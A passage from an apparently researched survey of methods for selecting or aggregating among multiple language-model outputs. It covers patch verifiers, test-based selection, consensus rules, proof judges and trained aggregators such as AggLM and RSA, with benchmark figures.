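For the first kind of verifier, they trained a second agent to write tests for each issue. They kept the patches that did best on the project's existing tests and scored each by the number of new tests it passed. This selected a correct patch for 43.7% of issues. The main problem was ties, because on most issues fewer than a fifth of the new tests distinguished the leading correct patches from the leading wrong ones. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, or failed even on the developers' own fix. On a few issues, up to 10% of the tests passed wrong patches and failed correct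 ones.

The second verifier was a 14-billion-parameter model that Jain and colleagues trained to read a patch together with a record of the agent's work and predict whether the patch was correct. It scored 42.8%. When they trained it on patches alone, the score fell to 37.6%, so the record contains useful information. But the record can also mislead the model, which on one wrong patch paid most attention to passages where the agent said its fix worked.

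Combining the verifiers raised the score to 51.0%. The hybrid keeps only the patches that the reading model rates highest and gives each one the score

$$s = \text{tests passed} + P(\text{correct})$$

where $P(\text{correct})$ is the reading model's estimate, between 0 and 1. The estimate can therefore only break ties. Suppose three patches pass 9, 9 and 8 tests and have estimates of 0.30, 0.70 and 0.95. Their scores are 9.30, 9.70 and 8.95, and the second patch wins. More than half of the hybrid's gain over the reading model came from the project's existing tests, which alone raised accuracy from 42.9% to 47.4%. More tests also helped more than more patches. Going from 16 to 21 patches per issue raised accuracy from 47.6% to 48.4%, while running the test-writing agent five more times raised it to 49.3%.

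### Searching for a test that separates the candidates

Most generated tests can't separate the candidates, so a system can search for one that does. *TestGRAD* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has a model read the project's existing tests and then add, update or delete some of them. If every candidate patch gives the same result, the model tries again, up to eight times, using a summary of what has already failed. Once a test passes on some patches and fails on others, a separate model uses the result to choose a patch.

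In the experiments by He and colleagues, each issue had four published patches, one from each of four leading agents. The best agent resolved 79.2% of issues alone, and a random choice among the four patches would also have scored 79.2%. Across three base models, a judge that only read the patches scored between 78.6% and 79.2%. The test-writing methods of Agentless and TRAE scored between 79.8% and 80.6%, and TestGRAD between 83.6% and 84.2%. Replacing TestGRAD's final choice with a count of tests passed lowered its best score from 84.2% to 80.8%. A test that wrongly fails the correct patch lowers that patch's count, but a model that examines the test may notice the mistake.

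A judge did help in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), where Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among three patches, one from each of three other models, and scored 78.2%. The best of those models scored 76.8% alone, so the gain was only seven issues. The table uses the recovery rate introduced earlier, which is the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that a selector captures. For R2E-Gym, it uses the result of a single attempt in place of a random pick.

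| Pool of patches | Selector | Random pick | Selected | Coverage | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R2E-Gym, 26 attempts | Generated and existing tests | 34.4% | 43.7% | 64.4% | 31% |
| R2E-Gym, 26 attempts | Model that reads code | 34.4% | 42.8% | 64.4% | 28% |
| R2E-Gym, 26 attempts | Hybrid | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 55% |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, three models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
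| TestGRAD, four agents | Judge that reads patches | 79.2% | 79.0% | 87.0% | −3% |
| TestGRAD, four agents | TRAE's tests | 79.2% | 80.6% | 87.0% | 18% |
| TestGRAD, four agents | TestGRAD | 79.2% | 84.2% | 87.0% | 64% |

The rows can be compared safely only within the same pool. Both of the best results come from the researchers' own methods, and neither comparison includes a majority vote. TestGRAD's four-agent result is also the best of six ensemble sizes. With a fifth and sixth agent, coverage rose to 88.0% but TestGRAD's score fell to 83.4%.

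Verifiers that don't run code also vary widely in quality. In *SWE-World* (2026), the agent resolved 55.0% of issues with a single attempt. Choosing among eight attempts per issue raised this to 59.4% with R2E-Gym's reading model, 59.6% with another published verifier and 68.2% with the paper's own verifier. That verifier writes a predicted test report before giving its verdict, which may explain its lead, but it was also more than twice the size of R2E-Gym's model. Even good verifiers fail to select some correct patches. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), choosing among 32 attempts added 4.5 to 7.9 points but still left a substantial gap to coverage.

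### Tests that accept wrong patches and reject correct ones

Like any other verifier, a generated test suite can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, measured how often both errors occur by running model-written tests on 82,579 patches for 619 issues. Tests by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches, the highest rate, but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Tests by Claude Opus 5 rejected 85.9% of the wrong patches and accepted 66.8% of the correct ones. The best system's tests classified every patch correctly on only 9.2% of the issues. The benchmark leaves out issues whose bugs most models could easily reproduce, so the rates would probably be better on ordinary issues.

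In one issue, the web server Caddy failed to start when a setting listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a wrong patch. It also required an error when the setting was empty, which was not in the issue, so it rejected a correct patch. Rejecting a correct patch does no harm if another correct one passes, but many correct patches can fail the same invented requirement.

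The official tests have gaps too. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. The task is to change a function that makes text safe to display. A second function, which processes web addresses, relies on its output. A patch that changes only the first function passes every official test, because none of them runs the second.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) introduced PatchDiff to find such cases by generating tests on which a patch and the developers' fix behave differently. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) gives the counts for 877 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. Running all of the developers' tests, including files that the benchmark skips, showed that 68 of the patches were wrong. PatchDiff flagged 260, of which 215 had passed all of the developers' tests. A difference from the developers'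 fix isn't always a mistake. When people examined 77 of the flagged patches, they judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

Formal verification replaces tests on a limited set of inputs with a proof that covers every input. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications of the correct behaviour for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. About a quarter of Claude Opus 4.8's patches that passed the hidden tests violated the specification on some input. Giving the model the correct specification raised the share of issues it resolved from 85.0% to 95.1%, but asking it to write its own did not help. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and the rest usually covered just part of the required behaviour. False positives therefore limit a proof checker, as they do other verifiers, unless somebody supplies the right specification.

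These audits also weaken the comparisons between patch selectors. The selectors in the table above are often only a few points apart, while a quarter of the patches counted as successes may be wrong. Some of the gains could come from choosing patches that pass the hidden tests without fully fixing the issue. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that tests can also reject a different but valid solution, because developers write them to check one particular change.

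A project may still reject a correct patch. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing patches written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches. Unlike human contributors, the agents could not revise their work after feedback. Maintainers also consider qualities that tests don't measure, such as readability, so a selector for real projects may need a model to review the code even when the tests are good.

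## Open-ended prompts and proofs: choosing without a reference answer

Many prompts have no short answer to compare and no test to run. A rule can still look for agreement if it measures how similar two answers are instead of asking whether they match. Given a similarity measure $s$, it returns the answer with the highest average similarity to the pool:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s(y_i, y_j)$$

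This rule is a form of minimum Bayes risk decoding. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) treats majority voting as the special case in which $s$ is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. The kind of prompt determines what $s$ should measure.

| Kind of prompt | Example | What agreement could mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several valid answers | Name variables to control for in a study | The samples' choices overlap |
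| Many checkable claims | Summarise a news article | Other samples make the same claims |
| Taste or judgement | Advise someone on a career change | Other samples give similar advice |

A written proof fits none of these rows. It is right or wrong, but it has no short answer to count.

### Several valid answers

*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, the study of split votes mentioned near the start, tests models on causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first affects the second. A typical task is to name any set of variables that a researcher could control for to measure the effect of $X$ on $Y$ without distortion from common causes. Often several sets would work.

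Suppose 60% of the samples are valid and spread evenly over $M$ different answers, while the other 40% all give the same invalid answer. Majority voting selects the invalid answer when $0.6/M < 0.4$, so it fails with as few as two valid answers.

The study's checker, CALVER, tests each solution against the graph without comparing it with the other samples. The model writes its solution in six labelled parts: the graph, the question, the proposed set, the derivation, the computed result and the final answer. A program gives one point for each part that passes its check. To check the proposed set, for example, it deletes the arrows that leave $X$ and tests whether controlling for the set removes every remaining connection between $X$ and $Y$. CALVER then returns the solution with the highest total, choosing the earliest if there is a tie. Checking a solution takes 1 to 8 milliseconds.

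The table shows results for 1,111 pools of eight samples. Some figures come from subtracting a reported difference from CALVER's score.

| Selector | Valid answers returned |
| --- | --- |
| CALVER | 42.1% |
| Majority vote | 30.8% |
| Reward model | 30.5% |
| Model's own confidence | 30.0% |
| Judge | 27.3% |
| CALVER's format checks only | 23.5% |

A larger judge, Qwen2.5-72B, only matched the vote. In a separate test with up to 32 samples from one model, CALVER's accuracy rose from 20.6% to 57.9%. Voting reached 32.5% and stopped improving after 16 samples.

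CALVER had a large advantage on these questions because its validity test is also the test used to grade the answers. Applying that test directly to each final answer would have found a valid one whenever the pool had one, but CALVER picked a valid answer in only 68.6% of the 226 pools where one was present and an invalid answer won the vote outright. The points for the other five parts in its score can probably outweigh the one for validity.

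Problems that describe the graph only in words give better evidence, because CALVER has to check each solution against the graph that solution proposes. On realistic stories, CALVER scored 50.9%, compared with 33.3% for voting. A version for logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars scored 63% on puzzles with four people, compared with 26% for voting. But if a program can reliably extract the graph from the text, it can solve the problem exactly. On plainly worded problems where extraction gave a usable graph, this approach scored 92.8%, compared with 83.7% for CALVER.

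The study also tried giving credit for partial agreement, by returning the set with the highest average overlap with the others in the pool. Across eight models, this changed the vote's accuracy by between −1.4 and +2.7 points. Partial credit doesn't help much when the common wrong answers also overlap with one another.

### Radial Consensus Score

A geometric form of agreement uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) scale the embedding $u_i$ of each final answer to length 1, average the embeddings, and return the answer closest to the average:

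$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} u_j, \qquad \hat{a} = \arg\min_{a_i} \lVert u_i - c \rVert$$

Because all the embeddings have the same length, the closest answer is also the one with the highest average cosine similarity to the pool. Other versions weight the average by how often each answer appears or by the probability the model assigns to it.

In one physics question from GPQA, six of ten samples gave the correct answer, $\gamma B$, but in six different forms, such as "gamma*B" or the formula followed by a comment. Voting by exact match produced a ten-way tie, while the geometric rule chose a correct sample. A vote that removed the comments and recognised equivalent formulas would also have chosen a correct one.

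With Qwen2.5-3B, the unweighted rule averaged 57.0% over five benchmarks, compared with 51.6% for voting. The largest gap was on GSM8K, where the rule scored 65.8% and voting scored 52.8%. But GSM8K answers are plain numbers, and a single answer at zero temperature scored 65.0%, so voting's much lower score suggests a problem with the samples or with how the program read their answers. The pool still contained empty and garbled outputs. With Cohere's Command A model on four benchmarks, the rule led voting by only 1.2 points.

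Nguyen and colleagues prove that the rule finds the correct answer in a large enough pool, provided that the average embedding points towards that answer. For a pool of $N$ samples split into one correct cluster of $k$ samples and one wrong cluster, their guarantee for the unweighted rule requires $k > N/2$. Even with the most favourable geometry, the guaranteed chance of success is only 18% when six of ten samples are correct, and 96% when nine are.

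Averaging can also favour an answer that few samples give. Suppose 45% of samples recommend buying a home, 45% recommend renting, and 10% say that it depends. If the embeddings for buying and renting are at right angles and the embedding for "it depends" lies halfway between them, "it depends" has an average similarity to the pool of 0.74, while buying and renting each have 0.52. The rule therefore returns "it depends", whether or not that is good advice. The researchers warn that the method may work less well with diverse valid answers or tight clusters of shared mistakes.

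They tested short final answers, not essays. When they embedded whole solutions, accuracy fell, because shared wording made the candidates hard to tell apart.

### Answers made of many claims

Unlike voting on a single answer, choosing among answers such as summaries and biographies requires balancing accuracy against completeness, because a text can be right about one thing and wrong about another. Scoring each text by the share of its claims that other samples also make would give 100% to a biography that states only an undisputed birthplace. Counting the shared claims instead would favour long texts.

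*ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) compares texts by their shared wording, without identifying their claims. It adds up the overlap in single words, pairs of consecutive words and triples. ModeX repeatedly splits the pool into two groups of similar texts and keeps the larger group until no clean split remains. It then returns the text most similar to the rest of its group. The table compares ModeX with scoring, using 16 samples per prompt. The scores for summaries are ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary on a scale from 0 to 100.

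| Rule | Summaries, Qwen | Summaries, Llama | Mathematics, Qwen | Mathematics, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single sample | 33.0 | 34.0 | 71.0% | 38.8% |
| ModeX | 34.3 | 35.8 | 78.0% | 49.3% |
| Judge | 32.7 | 34.5 | 74.7% | 38.7% |
| Reward model | 33.5 | 35.7 | 82.0% | 63.0% |

Agreement slightly beat reward-model scoring on summaries but did clearly worse on mathematics. The summary result is weak evidence of quality, because ModeX selects for common wording and ROUGE rewards it too. In one of the paper's examples, the chosen summary contradicts itself by saying that life began 3.8 billion years ago and that DNA-like fragments may have guided its evolution 4 billion years ago. Checking individual claims could catch this contradiction, which counting shared words can't detect.

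The method in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) clusters embeddings of whole texts and returns the text nearest the centre of the largest cluster. It beat a random pick by up to 17 points on MATH-500 but by only about one ROUGE point on news summaries. Texts near the centre were more reliable than those at the edge, though the evidence for this is also clearest on tasks with a right answer.

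### Self-certainty

Self-certainty needs neither other samples nor a verifier. It measures how far the model's probabilities at each step are from treating every token as equally likely. For an answer of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, define it as

$$-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\ln\left(V\,p_{ij}\right)$$

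where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of token $j$ at step $i$. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give 0, while probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.43. If the top token has 97% and the others 1% each, the value is 2.08. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so the score takes almost no extra computation, but the developer needs access to them.

On mathematics problems with clear final answers, picking the most certain sample was less accurate than voting with the same number of samples. Kang and colleagues therefore use certainty to weight the votes. They rank the $N$ samples from most to least certain and give the sample ranked $r$ $(N-r+1)^p$ votes, so $p=0$ is an ordinary vote and a very large $p$ selects the most certain sample's answer. This consistently beat ordinary voting on their reasoning tasks, but it requires answers that can match each other.

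Their open-ended test was code generation, where self-certainty beat both a single zero-temperature answer and Universal Self-Consistency. That doesn't show it can pick a good essay. Later results are mixed even on familiar tasks. Ontalvilla and colleagues found it competitive on code and summaries, but with Llama on MATH-500 its accuracy fell by about four points as the number of samples rose from 16 to 256. Choi and Li report that it lowered Llama's mathematics score from 38.8% to 27.3%, but they describe the method as choosing the answer with the lowest negative log-likelihood, which is a different formula, so their result may not be a fair test of self-certainty.

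### Written proofs

A correct final answer is weak evidence of a correct proof. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges with mathematical olympiad experience grade 5,062 proofs by six language models. When OpenAI's o3 reached the right final answer, only 59.5% of its proofs were valid. Voting on final answers therefore provides no way to choose among proofs that reach the same answer.

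The human grades are also imperfect. About a tenth of the proofs had two graders, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If each grader errs independently with probability $p$, then $(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904$, which gives an error rate of about 5%.

Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs per problem and choose among them. The model either judged each proof separately, with a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 7, or compared proofs in pairs in a tournament. In the main comparison, human graders accepted 26% of proofs without selection, 36% with separate judging and 47% with the better tournament. Separate judging stopped improving after about five proofs per problem, but the tournaments kept improving.

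o4-mini judged its own proofs with 81.3% accuracy and those of three other models with 83.1% to 86.9% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were also least accurate when judging their own proofs, but Qwen3 was not. A different judge of equal skill might therefore have selected better proofs.

Later studies disagree about tournaments. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader that scored each proof separately beat both an all-pairs tournament and a knockout. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, using two models and two problem sets, and found no consistent winner. They averaged 32 judgements per proof, which breaks most ties and may explain why the tournament lost its advantage. One of their sets had only 29 problems, so each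 problem changed the result by 3.4 points, and only 14 of those problems had a correct proof among the candidates.

For large pools, Mahdavi and colleagues combine the methods. A knockout tournament reduces 256 proofs to 16, and the judge then scores each remaining proof 32 times.

| Method for 256 proofs | Judge calls |
| --- | --- |
| Comparing every pair | 32,640 |
| Scoring every proof 32 times | 8,192 |
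| Knockout to 16, then 32 scores each | 752 |
| Knockout only | 255 |

On one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the combined method chose a correct proof half the time, while a simpler method without the extra scoring never did. The result is promising, but one problem is too few to show how much the extra calls help.

### How far to trust a proof judge

In the Open Proof Corpus, the majority of five GPT-5 verdicts matched the human grade 90.8% of the time, about as often as two human graders agreed with each other. Mahdavi and colleagues show why such a figure can mislead. On the same test, a rule that rejected every proof for a problem containing the word "triangle", and otherwise accepted proofs containing a row of three dashes, scored 65.1%, more than GPT-4.1. The rule worked because the models often failed at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote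 more correct proofs, separated sections with dashes. Neither clue would help much in choosing among one model's proofs of the same problem.

Judges also become less useful when correct proofs are rare. GPT-5 accepted 7 of 48 proofs of two very hard olympiad problems, although all 48 were wrong. At that rate, if 2% of a model's proofs were correct and GPT-5 accepted them all, only 12% of the accepted proofs would be correct. Neither taking the majority of five verdicts nor including a reference solution in the prompt fixed the problem.

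The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. With one prompt, Qwen3-30B approved almost every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it approved were correct. A stricter prompt raised that share to 58%, and the model still approved 87% of the correct proofs. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) finds a similar trade-off when combining verdicts. Requiring unanimous approval made approvals more reliable but missed more correct proofs than majority voting did. The best cheap open-weight judges matched the strongest commercial ones on pass-or-fail grading at 1% to 10% of the cost, which makes repeated judging more affordable.

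### Advice, essays and instructions

For most advice and writing, scoring means predicting which answer readers would prefer. The benchmark *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, ICLR 2025) introduced best-of-$N$ tests for reward models on such prompts. It uses 3,197 prompts from real users, covering tasks from translation to emotional support, with answers from 14 models. To pass a test, a reward model must rank the winning answer above every losing answer.

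On helpfulness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 83.8% on pairs and 70.5% on lists. Lower scores on lists are expected, because a list requires several correct comparisons. But list scores tended to be better predictors of how well a reward model selected answers on other benchmarks. More recent benchmarks, such as RGDT-Bench and *Time to REFLECT* (both described earlier), also test selection from a list.

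In Landesberg's chat experiment, GPT-5 captured 21% of the possible gain and identified the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On a sample of 500 prompts, other judges captured between 18.6% (Llama-3.3-70B) and 69.4% (GPT-5.2) of the possible gain. The reference scores came from an earlier evaluation, and Landesberg calls them proxies for true quality, so GPT-5.2's encouraging result still needs confirmation from human readers.

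A rubric splits the overall judgement into separate requirements. For advice on buying a home, these might include asking about savings, mentioning the cost of moving and explaining the risk of falling prices. The judge checks each requirement, and the selector returns the answer that meets the most. This makes the reasons for a choice easier to inspect. But five yes-or-no requirements allow only six scores, so ties are common, and a badly written answer can meet all five.

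There is little evidence that rubrics help judges choose among answers. More complicated criteria for helpfulness tended to make judges less accurate on RMB. On proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues found that adding a rubric or a reference proof didn't improve selection, and one of their two models did worse with both. A rubric did help one specially trained judge grade single proofs, raising the share of its approvals that were correct from 54% to 60%.

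### Loss of variety

When many answers are good, always choosing a typical one makes a system repetitive. Suppose 60% of a model's short stories end happily and 40% end sadly. If the system draws 15 stories for each user and returns one with whichever ending is more common among them, 79% of users get a happy ending. With 101 stories, about 98% do, so sad endings almost disappear, though no single user would notice.

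Scoring by a judge can select an unusual answer, which voting by agreement rarely does, but a judge that always favors the same kinds of answers also narrows the range. For creative work, a system could instead use scores only to remove bad answers, then pick at random from the rest. It could also group the remaining answers and show the user one from each group.

### When the judge and the grader share flaws

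A developer who selects answers with one judge and evaluates them with a similar judge will overestimate the improvement. In the earlier model, where a score is true quality plus an equally large error, the top scorer of eight answers is on average 1.0 standard deviations better than a typical answer, and the judge overrates it by another 1.0. A second judge whose errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5 with the first judge's would measure a gain of 1.5. If the first judge's scores were pure error, the true gain would be zero, but the second judge would still measure a gain of 0.7.

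Such overlap is easy to introduce by accident. GPT-4 Turbo produced the labels for RMB, and its successor GPT-4o ranked first overall. GPT-4o may have scored higher because its judgments resemble GPT-4 Turbo's, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet still beat it on helpfulness. In a check of 200 pairs, human annotators agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's labels only 75% to 78% of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues normally gave their human graders a list of possible flaws written by o4-mini, but they avoided this overlap by removing the lists when o4-mini was also the selector.

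A developer can reduce the problem with the following procedure:

1. Run the rules on the same saved pools, and grade only the prompts on which they return different answers.
2. Use a grader from a different model family than the selecting judge, and keep it out of all tuning. Models from different families still share some errors, so this step isn't enough by itself.
3. Ask people to compare a random sample of the chosen pairs, in random order and without knowing which rule chose which answer. Have two people grade some of the same pairs to measure how often they agree. If the model grader favours one rule and people favour the other, go by the people and collect more of their comparisons.
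4. Check whether length explains the result. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024) includes a baseline that simply returns the longest of 30 answers, and it reports length-controlled win rates, which adjust for differences in length. A selector that can't beat the longest answer has probably learned little about quality.
5. Count wins and losses, and apply the same test as for fixes and breaks. With 100 comparisons that aren't ties, a rule needs at least 61 wins for $p < 0.05$.

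## Models trained to write one answer from many samples

An aggregator model reads several samples and writes its own final answer, which may differ from all of them. Suppose a problem asks for the total cost of fencing and turfing a 12 by 9 metre garden, with fencing at $5 a metre and turf at $4 a square metre. Two samples each get one of the two costs right.

| | Fence | Turf | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
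| Sample 1, which takes 12 × 9 as 98 | $210 | $392 | $602 |
| Sample 2, which adds up only two sides | $105 | $432 | $537 |
| The two correct halves | $210 | $432 | $642 |
| The two wrong halves | $105 | $392 | $497 |

No selector can succeed here, because neither total is correct. An aggregator can combine the correct fence figure from the first sample with the correct turf figure from the second, so coverage no longer limits its accuracy. It can also combine the two wrong figures and produce a new error. When every sample gives the right answer, a selector has to return it, but an aggregator can still change it to a wrong one.

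A newly written answer can also miss checks that the samples went through. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a solver for ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. The solver's judges may write a new grid when several candidates each have part of the solution. They write the grid directly rather than as a program, so the system can't check it by running code, and it may contain new arithmetic or drawing mistakes.

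### AggLM: learning when to overrule the majority

Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a small aggregator called AggLM in four steps:

1. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 128 solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems, which the researchers split into 16 sets of eight.
2. They labelled a set hard if its most common answer was wrong and easy otherwise. They kept all the hard sets and added half as many easy ones.
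3. The aggregator, a copy of the same model, read the problem and the eight solutions without the long reasoning behind them. The prompt said that any, all or none of them might be correct, and asked the model to correct mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas.
4. The aggregator wrote eight responses to each prompt. A response earned 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 if not, and training made the responses that beat the group's average more likely.

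The table shows average accuracy over the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and HMMT, 120 problems in all, with eight solutions per problem. Each column uses solutions from a different source but the same 1.7-billion-parameter AggLM model.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single sample | 33.0% | 57.8% | 7.9% |
| Majority vote | 42.4% | 65.3% | 12.4% |
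| Best-of-8, AceMath-72B | 37.1% | 58.6% | 16.0% |
| Aggregator before training | 41.5% | 65.7% | 18.7% |
| AggLM | 46.5% | 68.9% | 19.9% |
| Coverage | 54.7% | 74.1% | 21.9% |

AggLM beat the plain vote on all four competitions with each source. In the first column, its lead is about five problems out of 120, or a third of the headroom. Zhao and colleagues averaged over 16 sets of solutions per problem, so little of that lead is sampling noise. The reward-model baselines may be weaker than necessary. A vote weighted by AceMath-72B's scores averaged 36.6% in the first column, below the plain vote, which suggests nobody had adjusted the scale of the scores.

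The mix of easy and hard sets made a large difference.

| Easy sets per 100 hard sets | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 41.7% |
| 5 | 45.7% |
| 50 | 46.5% |
| 270 (all of them) | 43.0% |

Zhao and colleagues explain the first row by arguing that hard sets alone give too few rewards to learn from. Another likely cause is that the majority is wrong in every hard set, so a model trained only on these sets can learn to distrust majorities in general. Adding a small share of easy sets was enough to prevent the problem. When all the easy sets are included, copying the majority answer usually earns the reward, so the model gets little practice at anything else.

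The trained aggregator improved most on majority voting when the most common answer had few of the eight votes. When the majority was large, the two methods performed about equally well.

A solution took about 10,800 tokens on average and an aggregation about 3,400, so aggregating eight solutions added 4% to the tokens written. On three of the four competitions, AggLM with eight solutions beat a vote over 16 solutions.

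Training the solver on the same problems raised its single-sample accuracy by only 1.5 points, so the additional training problems alone do not explain the gain. A single model trained to both solve and aggregate averaged 45.7% as an aggregator, nearly as good as the dedicated aggregator.

### Aggregating again and again

AggLM reads its samples once, whereas Recursive Self-Aggregation (RSA) repeats the process in rounds (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*). RSA starts with a pool of $N$ solutions. To write each new solution, the model reads $K$ of the old ones, drawn at random, and tries to improve on them. The $N$ new solutions then replace the old pool. After the last round, RSA returns a random solution from the pool.

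With $N=16$ and $K=4$, each solution appears in four of the next round's 16 prompts on average. The chance that it appears in none is $(3/4)^{16}$, or 1%. A good idea found in only one sample will therefore almost always reach the next round, even though each prompt holds only four solutions.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct after ten rounds. The vote used 160 samples, to match the number of solutions that RSA writes.

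| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SuperGPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single sample | 43.9% | 27.2% | 49.6% | 41.9% |
| Majority vote | 68.3% | 35.0% | not run | 48.2% |
| Revising one solution ten times | 53.3% | 39.2% | 51.4% | 43.5% |
| Aggregating four solutions once | 56.5% | 36.2% | 51.9% | 45.9% |
| RSA | 73.2% | 47.6% | 56.7% | 47.4% |

RSA led voting by one or two problems on AIME and about four on HMMT, but voting was slightly ahead on SuperGPQA's multiple-choice questions. Both methods generated the same number of solutions but did not use the same amount of computation. A solution could be up to 8,192 tokens long, so one RSA aggregation might have to read 33,000 tokens before writing anything.

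Reading two solutions instead of one brought the largest improvement, and reading more than three added little on most tasks. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct answer, but good reasoning takes more rounds to spread through it. Over the rounds, the accuracy of a single solution rose towards the pool's coverage. On LiveCodeBench, coverage fell by 6–8%, so aggregation also lost some correct programs.

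Venkatraman and colleagues also found that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model worse at combining several solutions into one. It trains the model on the problem text alone, while most RSA prompts also include four solutions. RSA scored lower with the ordinarily trained model than with the original on four of five benchmarks. In aggregation-aware training, half the prompts contain only a problem and half also contain four solutions by the original model. The model is again rewarded for a correct final answer. RSA with this model scored higher than with the ordinarily trained model on all five benchmarks, and higher than with the original on every benchmark except AIME. It improved on code even though the training data had no programming problems.

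In *PaCoRe*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give token counts for a similar method with several rounds. Their 8-billion-parameter model passes only the conclusion of each solution to the next round, so the prompts stay short. For mathematics, they trained it on problems where fewer than nine of 24 stored solutions were correct, so that copying the majority would seldom earn the reward. The table shows results on HMMT 2025.

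| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vote over 4 | 82.3% | 193,000 |
| PaCoRe, 4 solutions | 88.1% | 243,000 |
| Vote over 16 | 85.9% | 773,000 |
| PaCoRe, 16 solutions | 92.9% | 869,000 |
| Vote over 256 | 84.7% | 12,376,000 |
| PaCoRe, 32 solutions, then 4 | 94.5% | 1,796,000 |

Voting stopped improving at 16 samples, so more votes would not have matched PaCoRe. But the votes came from the model before PaCoRe's training, and some of the gain could be because that training made the model a better solver. GPT-5, a much stronger model, scored 93.2% with about 16,000 tokens. The small model scored slightly higher but wrote over 100 times as many tokens.

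### Training the generator and the aggregator together

AggLM was trained on stored solutions from a fixed generator, so if the generator later changes, the aggregator receives solutions unlike those it trained on. A generator trained only to be right on each attempt also tends to produce solutions that all use one approach, so the aggregator receives near-copies. ParaGator, a method from *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trains one model as both generator and aggregator at once, and the aggregator always receives the model's current solutions. The aggregator is rewarded for a correct answer and the generator for coverage, measured as pass@$k$.

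Suppose the model writes $n$ solutions to a problem, $w$ of them wrong, and let $P$ be the pass@$k$ estimate for that group. Training changes the probability of each solution in proportion to its advantage $A$:

$$A_{\text{correct}} = 1 - P, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = 1 - P - \frac{\binom{w-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n-1}{k-1}}$$

With $n=8$ and $k=4$, a single correct solution gives $P = 0.5$, so it gets an advantage of 0.5 and each wrong one gets −0.07. If five or more are correct, any four solutions must include a correct one, so every advantage is zero and the pass@$k$ reward stops changing the model on that problem. With five correct, ordinary training would still give correct solutions an advantage of 0.375 and wrong ones −0.625, which could make the model less likely to try unusual approaches that might solve other problems.

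The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition problems, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no earlier training in following instructions.

| What the training rewards | First solutions | After one aggregation | After three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 15.5% | 14.3% | 11.5% |
| Generator only | 24.9% | 26.5% | 28.1% |
| Aggregator only, on stored solutions | 19.7% | 25.5% | 31.5% |
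| Both, for single correct answers | 24.9% | 26.7% | 27.5% |
| ParaGator | 26.2% | 30.3% | 34.0% |

The untrained model got worse with every round. Training both jobs on current solutions did not help much by itself, and after three rounds it performed worse than training on stored ones. Results improved when the generator's reward changed to pass@$k$. Each further round replaces the whole pool, so total compute grows with the number of rounds.

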